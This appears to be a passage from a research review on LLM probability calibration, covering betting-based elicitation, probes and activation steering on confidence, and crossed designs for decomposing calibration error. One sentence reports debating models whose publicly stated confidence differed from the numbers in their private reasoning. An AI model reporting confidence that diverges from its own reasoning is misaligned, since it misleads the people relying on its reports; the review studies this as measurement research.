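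Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, collected both. Before each of the 104 matches, four models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and bet up to $100 of virtual money. The models favored the same outcome in 92% of matches but bet very differently:

| Model | Bets placed | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return |
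|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | .85 | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | .54 | +3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | .53 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | −.20 | −18.1% |

Grok's staking doesn't seem close to Kelly's rule, although Ding and colleagues describe it that way. A Kelly stake depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the market's, and Grok's stakes had a correlation of only .13 with that gap. Under Kelly's rule, a bettor who gives a favorite a 70% chance should skip it if it pays $1.40 per dollar, since the average return is 98 cents, but should bet on an outsider with a 25% chance that pays $5. Claude's larger stakes on less likely outcomes may therefore have followed from its stated probabilities, even though they lost money.

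The returns don't show which model bet more sensibly. Favorites did unusually well in this tournament, and betting $100 on the market's favorite in every match would have returned 10.0%, about the same as Grok's return. Gemini's average stake was $84, so the $100 limit left it little room to bet more when it was more confident.

### Promised rewards

Some prompts promise the model a score to encourage honest probabilities. Sun and colleagues told models that a report of $p$ would earn $1-(1-p)^2$ if the event happened and $1-p^2$ if it didn't. This is one minus the Brier score, so a model maximizes its expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The rule is equivalent to a set of small bets with break-even probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Reporting 5% means accepting every bet that breaks even below 5%. Like the Brier score, the rule gives little incentive to be accurate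 about probabilities near 0% or 100%. It also assumes that the forecaster wants more points and, as Luo and colleagues note, is indifferent to risk.

Researchers can pay human subjects real money and assume that they prefer more of it. Yamin and colleagues argue that this assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that a promise of payment in a simulated task is hard to make credible. The model can't spend the points, and nothing about it changes when the conversation ends. Pal and colleagues' betting prompt even states that no real money is involved. A scoring rule in a prompt may still clarify what the researcher wants, or lead the model to imitate a careful forecaster.

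Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probabilities with and without a squared-error scoring rule in the prompt. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of answers differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. For Llama, the rule changed the answers considerably more. The two stronger models may already have been giving their best estimates, or the rule may not work as an incentive for them.

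Rewards do have consequences during training, because they change the model's weights. Sun and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on a weather-forecasting task with different rewards, and then tested probabilities and decisions in separate conversations:

| What training rewarded | Change in belief loss | Change in total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate stated probabilities | −.125 | −.024 |
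| Good decisions | −.020 | −.184 |

Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities also made its decisions agree with those probabilities less often, by 16 percentage points. The model learned either to state more accurate probabilities without using them in its decisions, or to make better decisions without being able to state why. After such training, there may be no single probability that explains both a model's stated estimates and its decisions.

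### Bets as a format of their own

Bets can introduce artifacts too. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o gave 1:1 in 81% of cases when asked for fair betting odds on its answers to questions about causes. Those odds literally mean a 50% chance, but the model probably misunderstood the format. Bets can also serve as messages to others. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that when debating models placed public bets on themselves, the confidence they expressed differed from the numbers in their private reasoning in 20.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% in the setting with the fewest mismatches.

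Rounding also distorts beliefs inferred from stakes. With a market probability of 2% and a belief of 5%, the Kelly stake is $3.06 out of $100. Rounding the stake to $5 implies a belief of 6.9%, and rounding it to the nearest $10 results in no bet.

Small yes-or-no bets at varied odds avoid much of this. The model doesn't choose an amount, a fixed loss of one point makes the stake limit irrelevant, and the researcher infers the estimate from the odds at which the model starts to accept. Smolin and Wilder used such bets at 2:1, 4:1, 9:1 and 19:1, which break even at 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They matched each bet with two other versions of the same decision, one stating the threshold directly and the other stating the penalty for each of the two possible mistakes. Nine models made these decisions and stated probabilities for 500 cases each of kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf,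 and predicting the results of social science experiments.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the choice a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted the other answers over 90% as well as a belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from all the remaining answers. Pal and colleagues found weaker agreement, but they used older models, freely chosen stakes and different tasks.

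Varying the odds can also help distinguish compressed reports from loss aversion. The table shows the lowest stated probability at which each of two hypothetical models would accept a bet. One model divides the log-odds of its estimates by 1.56 when reporting them. The other reports its estimates accurately but weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

| Break-even probability | Compressed reports | Dislike of losing |
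|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 10% |
| 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 80% | 71% | 89% |
| 95% | 87% | 97% |

When the threshold for betting is below 50%, a model that is reluctant to bet and a model that compresses its reports toward 50% both seem to require too high a stated probability before they bet, so the two are easier to distinguish at thresholds above 50%, where the model with compressed reports seems to require too low a one. All of Smolin and Wilder's thresholds were at or below 33%, so reluctance to bet could look like compression in their data. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds, which would count against strong compression in its reports.

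But the prompts told the models to reason before choosing. A model that writes "about 13%" in its reasoning and compares it with a threshold of 5% will act on the compressed number. Its choice will then agree with its report whatever its estimate was, so the choice is not an independent measurement of that estimate. Removing the reasoning would avoid this problem, but it can make models worse at working out which choice is better, as happened with GPT-5.5.

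A comparison with equal prizes requires no such calculation. The researcher offers a choice between one point if the event happens and one point if a ball drawn at random from a box of 1,000 is a winner, and varies the number of winning balls. Any model that prefers more points should choose the likelier prize, regardless of its attitude to risk. If its estimate is 1%, it should choose the event over a box with 5 winning balls, but choose the box if it has 20. A model might also choose the box because its odds are known. To check, the researcher can offer a choice between one point if the event does not happen and one point if a ball drawn from a box with 980 winning balls is a winner. A model that chose the box with 20 winning balls because its estimate is 1% should now bet against the event, while one that favors known odds will choose the box again.

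## What internal activations add to the stated number

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads or writes. The model computes its logits from the last layer's activations, so researchers can look for an estimate in the activations before the model outputs a digit or an action.

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model that a researcher trains to predict something from the activations while the language model stays unchanged. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight:

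$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training picks the $w$ and $b$ that best predict past outcomes, such as whether the model's answers were right. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions better than the stated number does, the activations contain information that is missing from the stated number.

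A probe can't show that the model uses this information, because it is trained on outcomes, which can add knowledge the model may not have. Suppose the model that reports 5% for 1% events really does estimate 5%. The probe will learn to give 1% wherever the activations encode 5%. If the model instead estimates 1% and only its report is inflated, the probe will also give 1%. So the probe is better calibrated than the report whether the error is in the model's estimate or only in its report.

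The activations may not contain an estimate at all. If they record only that a question is about football, and the model gets 40% of football questions right, the probe will learn to output 40%.

### A probe on a forecasting model

The closest direct test of whether forecasting errors lie in the report or in the estimate comes from Sarfati and colleagues. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, has special training in forecasting. It answered questions from a dataset called OpenForesight, such as which stadium will host a match, usually with five news articles in the prompt. It also stated the probability that its answer was right. The probe read the activations of a middle layer over the prompt and the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested it on 302 new questions, which the model answered ten times each, and repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models:

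| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | .093 | .044 | .76 | .76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | .287 | .054 | .67 | .77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | .255 | .102 | .69 | .78 |

Eternis was close to calibrated when it stated less than 50% confidence, but answers it gave 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. Sampling doesn't explain this overconfidence, since mean confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.6. The written reasoning doesn't seem to explain it either, since a larger version of the model stated almost the same confidence when it had to answer without reasoning.

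Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The Eternis result only weakly supports this. The probe and the stated number separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, so the probe's advantage was in the scale of its probabilities, which it could have learned from the outcomes. Anyone with the same outcomes could correct the stated numbers without using activations, by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%.

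Comparing the probe with the stated number after recalibration is fairer. Sarfati and colleagues do this on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated number was better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of .125 against .143, but the probe ranked the answers better. Its AUROC was .929, against .865 for the best alternative, the token probability of the whole response.

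The GLM results are stronger evidence that the stated number leaves out information, because recalibrating it with an increasing curve can't raise AUROC. Part of the AUROC gain may come from reasoning that already contains a draft answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the gain was .110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval .069 to .149) and .055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

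Even so, the information missing from the stated number may be whether the articles in the prompt offer a plausible answer, rather than a probability. Eternis was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well by detecting a plausible answer, even if the model hadn't turned that fact into an estimate. Consistent with this, probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about .76.

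In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed an article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one. In 84% of 1,792 cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability. The probe must therefore be detecting something related to the forecast, though the change in evidence could also affect the two independently.

None of this tests small probabilities, because the questions ask how likely the model's own best answer is to be right. A probe that improves on reports of 93% may not improve on a report of 5%.

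### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a model has a better estimate than the one it states, its decisions might follow the better one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate query, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence in it using one of ten classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain". They also took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it with temperature scaling.

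| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated, after isotonic regression | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .266 | .001 | .546 | .746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .241 | .018 | .533 | .631 |
| Qwen 80B | .187 | .005 | .604 | .703 |
| DeepSeek 671B | .159 | .032 | .559 | .681 |

With an AUROC near .5, the stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A curve that mapped all of GPT-4o's reports to its overall accuracy, 63.7%, would also have brought its ECE close to zero, so the fall in ECE doesn't prove that the models had good estimates on a bad scale.

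The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Stated confidence from the first round helped predict which questions each model would abstain on, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probability, question difficulty and topic. Token probability also improved the prediction beyond what stated confidence provided. Stated confidence was therefore useful for predicting whether a model would commit to an answer, but poor for predicting whether the answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) draws the same distinction from a two-stage abstention experiment.

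This counts against treating the whole error as an elicitation artifact. We would not expect a number that arose only in the final choice of words to predict a decision in a different conversation. If the same faulty confidence shapes both the stated number and the decision, that is genuine miscalibration. The link is modest, however, and the model may have sometimes abstained because it thought no option was correct, not because it was unsure which one was. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

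Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only .59, slightly below the token probability. They then took the part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures didn't explain, and found that it predicted abstention no better than chance (.51). If an unreported estimate guided Gemma's decisions, this part of the score should have predicted abstention. But a probe this weak could have missed such an estimate, so the result is only mild evidence against one. Other information in the same activations did predict abstention well beyond both measures, with an AUROC of .77, but nobody has identified it yet.

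### Changing the activations

Probes find correlations. To test for causes, researchers can add a chosen vector to the activations and watch what the model does, which is called activation steering:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}$$

Kumaran and colleagues computed $v$ from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In half of them, the probability of its answer was far above the probability of abstaining, and in the other half the gap was small. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as it answered more questions that it would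 otherwise have skipped.

This direction in the activations affects whether Gemma answers, but it is less clear whether it represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision. But they measure the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. Gemma picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when that gap is negative, and the explanation is nearly the same thing as the outcome. A vector that made Gemma more likely to answer, without changing its estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, could produce the same figures.

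*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used probes and steering on three open models and found orthogonal directions for calibration and stated confidence, so moving along one leaves the reading along the other unchanged. This is consistent with stated confidence being detached from what the activations contain about accuracy. It is not strong evidence on its own, because almost any two random directions are close to orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is about .016.

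### What confidence training changes

Another approach is to train a model to state better probabilities and then look at which part of it changed. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. The Brier score uses the same penalty, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. ECE fell from .383 to .049 and the Brier score from .504 to .166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant report of 35.8% would have a Brier score of .230, so the trained model's stated confidence must distinguish some right answers from wrong ones.

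Guo and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities token by token before and after this training. They changed mainly at the confidence digit and hardly at all in the reasoning. The researchers also compared the activations at that digit in every layer, using a measure that equals 1 when the pattern of similarities between examples is the same in both models, and found values close to 1. When they translated the activations of successive layers into digits, the difference appeared in the late layers. Right and wrong answers both ended up with high digits before training, but wrong answers ended up with low digits afterward.

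Training mainly changed $g$, the measurement chain's mapping from the estimate to the reported number. It also widened the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers. Because the activations were almost unchanged, that improvement most likely came from information already present in them. The similarity measure can detect changes in activations, since it fell in the late layers when Guo and colleagues instead trained the model to flag doubt in the middle of its reasoning.

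This is the best evidence for an unreported signal, but it doesn't show that the signal is a calibrated estimate. The rewards depended on outcomes, so the late mapping could have learned how often confident answers fail, just as a probe does. The similarity measure also mostly reflects large differences between examples and could miss a small change that matters. Guo and colleagues call their interventions on single tokens suggestive rather than definitive.

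### What instruction tuning changes

Training a model to follow instructions tends to make its stated confidence worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. For eight classification tasks, the paper's "internal" confidence is the token probability of the chosen option, not a measure read from activations, so it has the faults of token probabilities.

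The ECE of stated confidence averaged .191 for base models and .287 for instruction-tuned ones. The distance between stated and token confidence also grew, from .241 to .271. Across questions, stated and token confidence were weakly correlated in both groups, at .118 and .172, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Instruction tuning raised the calibration error without clearly weakening this correlation.

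Some of the gap between base and tuned models may come from the prompts. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models' prompts gave only instructions about the format. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores in such examples change the spread of the model's answers. They describe their study as diagnostic, not causal.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense separate the effect of instruction tuning on calibration from that of the chat format. Instruction tuning alone harmed calibration, and the chat format harmed it further because models were more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The same answer is equally likely to be right whoever gives it, so the error added by the chat format depends on how the prompt presents the answer.

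### An unreported estimate or a new one

Some models' activations clearly contain information about correctness that is missing from their stated probabilities. The evidence that they also contain a calibrated probability is much weaker. Sarfati and colleagues' probe was less well calibrated on questions from other sources. Its ECE rose from .044 to .064 on questions from Sky Sports and .140 on those from Al Jazeera, compared with .089 and .178 for the stated numbers. A probe whose scale was learned from one set of outcomes would be expected to be less well calibrated on another, although the model's own estimates may also have been worse on those questions.

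A probe trained without forecast outcomes would be more informative. A researcher could train it on questions with a known chance, such as draws from boxes with different numbers of winning balls, and then apply it to real events for which the model reports 5%. If 1% of those events happened, a probe reading of 1% would suggest that the error is in the report, while a reading of 5% would suggest that the model's internal estimate is probably too high.

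This assumes that a model encodes calculated and judged probabilities in the same way, which may be false. The choice between betting on an event and betting on a box of balls can test this. Steering along the probe's direction should change which boxes the model prefers to the event, even when the model writes no probability. If steering changes only the written number, the probe has found part of the reporting step, not the estimate itself.

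## Dividing the measured error among its causes

A researcher can vary several features of a measurement in every combination (a crossed design) and work out how much of the calibration error disappears when each one changes. Any error that remains in every combination may be genuine miscalibration, or it may come from a feature that nobody varied.

### A crossed design

The questions, evidence and recorded outcomes stay the same throughout. Two settings for each of four features give 16 combinations, or cells:

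| Feature | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Whole percentages | Percentages with decimals |
| Wording | The chance that the event happens | The same, averaged with 100% minus the chance that it doesn't |
| Decoding | The printed number | The mean over all numbers the model could have printed |
| Number of answers | One | Ten, averaged in log-odds |

Only changes to the scale and the wording require new responses from the model. Two scales and two wordings make four prompts, so 1,000 events with ten responses per prompt require 40,000 responses. The researcher can compute results for the other settings from the same output if the provider reveals enough token probabilities. If the model is estimating the probability that its own answers are correct, those answers must also stay the same across prompts, as in the experiment by Kim and Kang. Otherwise a prompt that lowers accuracy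 will seem to raise overconfidence.

For each cell, the researcher estimates ECE, the calibration slope and intercept, and AUROC. The researcher uses half of the questions to choose formats and fit corrections, and the other half to measure the error. Questions that depend on the same event belong in the same half.

Each prompt needs several answers per question, because a single answer can't distinguish random variation from an effect that the wording has only on some questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which language models do the scoring, uses three runs for a similar reason. A single run can't distinguish random variation from an effect specific to one combination of tested system, question and scoring model. Measuring the effect of wording also requires more than one prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes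 that resampling at a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise, and proposes scoring 210 responses under three paraphrases of the instructions.

A high correlation between the answers to two wordings is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence in two equivalent ways on 100 questions, and the answers had correlations of .84 to .88. But if the only effect of changing the wording were to add ten points to every answer, the correlation would be 1. Whether .84 is low depends on how strongly the answers from two runs of the same prompt correlate.

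The analysis must also account for which prompts share a setting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combined two sets of six prompt components into 36 prompts. Treating these prompts as independent gave a reliability of .629, while the correct analysis, which accounted for their shared components, gave .257. Likewise, combining four scales with four wordings produces 16 prompts but still tests only four scales.

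### An invented example

Suppose a study varies only the scale and the number of answers, and gets these values for ECE (the numbers are invented):

| | One answer | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Default scale | .12 | .08 |
| Finer scale | .09 | .07 |

If the researcher changes the scale first, the error falls by .03, and averaging then removes another .02. If averaging comes first, it removes .04 and the finer scale only .01. The scale therefore accounts for .03 or .01 of the same error, depending on the order. One solution is to average over both orders:

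$$\text{scale} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(.12-.09)+(.08-.07)\big] = .02$$

$$\text{noise} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(.12-.08)+(.09-.07)\big] = .03$$

The shares add up to the .05 that the two changes remove together, and .07 remains. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. With four features there are 24 possible orders, and the calculation uses all 16 cells.

A finer scale alone reduces the error by .03 and averaging alone reduces it by .04, but together they reduce it by .05, so their effects overlap by .02. This can happen because averaging also produces values between the points on the default scale, such as 92.5% from 90% and 95%. The formula splits the overlap equally only by convention, so a study should also give the range over all orders of making the changes, here .01 to .03 for the scale and .02 to .04 for noise.

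The order of edits matters in real data too. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the instruction to give only a short guess raised the AUROC of token probabilities by .109 or .173, depending on which other edits were already in place. Kim and Kang decline to treat either figure as the instruction's share.

Shares of ECE can also hide errors that cancel. Averaging can move a cautious but noisy model's slope from .75 to 1.41 while barely changing ECE. The share for noise is then near zero, even though the change in slope shows that the noise was large.

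Averaging may remove little of the error in practice. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, collected five forecasts from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on each of 965 questions about news events. Using the median of the five instead of a single forecast lowered ECE only from .110 to .107 and the Brier score from .187 to .179. The median still contains some random error, but the small drop in ECE suggests that noise explains little of the miscalibration.

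### Why a successful correction doesn't identify the cause

Suppose that in the invented example, Platt scaling fitted to half of the questions lowers the remaining error from .07 to .02 on the other half. The .05 it removed could have come from the way the model reports its estimates or from errors in the estimates themselves, because the same formula would work equally well in either case.

Let $q$ be the model's estimate, $g(q)$ its report, and $f(q)$ the frequency of events with that estimate. If $g$ is strictly increasing, the frequency of events with the report $r$ is

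$$h(r) = f\big(g^{-1}(r)\big)$$

Recalibration estimates $h$. It can't recover $f$ and $g$ separately, because many pairs of functions combine into the same $h$. In log-odds, the slopes simply multiply. If the estimates have a calibration slope of $b$ and reporting divides their log-odds by $c$, the reports have a slope of $bc$. All of these models report 5% for events that happen 1% of the time:

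| Slope of the estimates, $b$ | Reporting divides log-odds by $c$ | Estimate behind a report of 5% | Slope of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1% | 1.56 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5% | 1.56 |
| 1.56 | 1 | 5% | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.95 | 0.3% | 1.56 |

The same correction works for all four. In the last row, the model's estimates are too extreme, but its reports are so compressed that it looks too cautious.

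Isotonic regression has the same limitation. If a model writes 95 for every event it estimates at between 60% and 98%, no recalibration of its reports can separate those events. But a model that really estimates 95% for all of them would produce the same data.

Improved calibration after training doesn't show what caused the original error either. When Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with the log score as the reward, its ECE fell from .110 to .043. They used a statistical model to divide the improvement in the Brier score into less bias (an average forecast that is too high or too low), less noise and more information. Less bias lowered the score by 6.1%, less noise by 2.6% and more information by 1.3%. All the forecasts used the same prompt and number format, so the bias could have been in the model's estimates or in how it reported them.

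To separate the explanations, a researcher needs evidence that affects estimates and reports differently. For a model that reports 5% for 1% events, three tests can do this:

| Test | Estimate 1%, distorted report | Estimate 5%, faithful report |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for odds instead of a percentage | Answer moves toward 1% if odds distort less | Answer stays near 5% |
| Offer a bet that breaks even at 2% | Model refuses | Model accepts |
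| Ask about a box with 10 winning balls in 1,000 | Model may report 5% | Model reports 1% if it misjudges only real events |

Each test has a weakness. Two formats may share a distortion, so agreement between them doesn't rule one out, and the bet works only if the model acts on its estimate. In the box-of-balls test, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a correct one because the right answer is known. A correct answer shows that the model can express 1%, but a habit of caution may affect only uncertain forecasts, as the skew did in *OptimismBench*.

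### Signatures of each cause

The table shows what each cause would do if it acted alone:

| Cause | Calibration slope | Listing more outcomes | Averaging repeated answers | Ranking of events | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Near 1, except in the tails | No effect | Little effect | Ties between similar events | Can differ when reports are equal |
| Default number | Depends on the number | No effect | Little effect | Ties between very different events | Can differ when reports are equal |
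| Random error | Below 1 | No effect | Slope rises toward 1 | Improves with averaging | Also vary between runs |
| Pull toward equal shares, in the report only | Above 1 with two outcomes | Excess on a rare event shrinks in proportion to 1/n | No effect | Unchanged if the number of outcomes is fixed | Fit more extreme probabilities |
| Cautious reporting | Above 1 | No effect | No effect | Unchanged | Fit more extreme probabilities |
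| Answers based on different evidence | 1 for single answers | No effect | Slope rises above 1 | Improves with averaging | Fit the report from the same run |
| Genuine miscalibration | Above or below 1, but the same in every format | No effect | No effect | The same in every format | Fit the reports |

Cautious reporting and genuine underconfidence differ only in the last column, so decisions are especially important for telling them apart. Changing the format helps only if the new format makes the model report less cautiously.

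The evidence for these signatures varies in strength. In Dai and Wang's study, the wider spread of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–20 scale points to default numbers. Yuan and colleagues' ten-run averages point to random error. Kim and Kang found that the prompt changed the ranking of token probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues found that decisions carried information missing from the stated probabilities. The evidence for the row on equal shares comes mainly from studies of people.

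### What the remainder can hide

Genuine miscalibration could be lower or higher than the 0.07 that remains in the invented example. It would be lower if the 0.07 included an artifact that the study didn't vary, such as caution that appears in every number format. It would be higher if an artifact offset part of the genuine error. For example, if a model's estimates have a slope of 0.64 and its reporting divides their log-odds by 1.56, its reports have a slope of 1 and look perfectly calibrated.

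Some of the remainder may be due to chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 1,000 questions, with reports spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With ten bins of 100 questions each, the observed frequencies will differ a little from the reports, and the expected ECE is about .03. A researcher can estimate the error expected from chance by simulating outcomes with each report treated as the true probability. The researcher can't simply subtract this estimate from .07, because chance adds less to ECE when the real gaps are large.

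A new format may also change the estimate itself. Copying the same written reasoning into every cell reduces this problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as different wordings of one measurement only if they keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same. It counts changes to any of these as separate features.

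In one of Messing's examples, a test on MMLU questions, the prompts' wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A further prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the token limit cut off many of the answers to it. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%, making a parsing failure look like a large effect of wording.

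Choosing the best format and measuring its error on the same questions makes that format look better than it is. If $K$ formats are equally good and each measured error has independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of them will on average understate the true error by

$$\sigma \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]$$

where the $Z$s are standard normal variables. Messing uses this formula for developers who submit several versions of a model to a leaderboard and publish only the best result. With eight formats and $\sigma = .01$, the understatement is .014, most of the .02 that the invented example attributes to the scale. Testing the chosen format on the held-out half of the questions removes this advantage.

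This objection applies less to Dai and Wang's preference for the 0–20 scale, because that scale had the highest metacognitive efficiency for all seven models. It may not be the best scale elsewhere, though. *I-CALM* (2026) compared several confidence formats for GPT-4o mini, including 0–20, with the rest of the setup fixed, and then used 0–1 for its other experiments.

### Published decompositions

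No published study appears to vary scale, wording, decoding and repetition together on questions with known outcomes. Several cover part of the design:

| Study | What it varied | What it measured or divided | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Questions, wording, temperature, models, repetition | Variance of scores | Calibration error |
| *OptimismBench* | Models, scenarios, subjects | Variance of the skew between good and bad outcomes | Outcomes |
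| Jhang | Hearsay or fact; one estimate or five | Movement of reports after new evidence | Outcomes |
| Dai and Wang | Number scales | ECE and metacognitive efficiency | Crossing with wording and repetition |
| Kim and Kang | Prompts, ways of combining token probabilities, rules for correctness | Gap between stated and token confidence | Repeated answers |
| Turtel and colleagues | Training rewards, one forecast or five | Bias, information and noise in the Brier score | Wording and scale |

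Not all the shares in these studies describe error. *OptimismBench* attributes 35% of the variance in skew to the model, 24% to the scenario and 4% to the subject, with 37% unexplained. These figures show which factors the skew varies with, but not how far the probabilities are from the truth. If a model reported 5% for every 1% event under every prompt, prompts would account for none of the variance, yet all the reports would be five times too high.

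The variance studies do show how to plan a larger experiment. A simplified version of Messing's formula gives the variance of an average over $N$ questions, $V$ wordings and $R$ answers to each prompt:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NVR}$$

Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from prompt wording, so a large study with one prompt can produce a narrow interval around an unrepresentative result. When Messing scored 2,000 chatbot comparisons with a single model and prompt, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all the models and prompts only 78% of the time. A small pilot study can show which source of error is largest before a researcher pays for the full study.

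### What to report

A calibration study should publish results for every combination of prompt and scoring method it tests, not only the best one. Kim and Kang combined three prompts with two ways of combining token probabilities. Across these six methods, the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence varied by .336 on average. In 9 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, which kind of confidence was better calibrated depended on the method. Their reporting checklist includes the full prompt, the exact answer scored, the rule for correctness, the bins used for ECE, and intervals that compare methods on the same questions.

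ECE needs a measure of ranking beside it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement between repeated answers. Their ECEs were .036, .037 and .043, too close to tell apart, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (These ECE figures come from partly different sets of questions, a problem that a crossed design avoids.)

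For dividing the error, readers also need:

- the slope and intercept in each cell, which show the direction of the error;
- each feature's average share and its range over all orders, with intervals from resampling whole questions;
- the shares under both equal-width and equal-mass bins, since the choice of bins can change the apparent effect of a scale tenfold;
- the number of unreadable answers in each cell and what the software did with them;
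- the results of any bets and known-odds questions, including those that disagree with the stated probabilities;
- the raw answers before clipping, averaging or recalibration, so that others can test causes the study left out.
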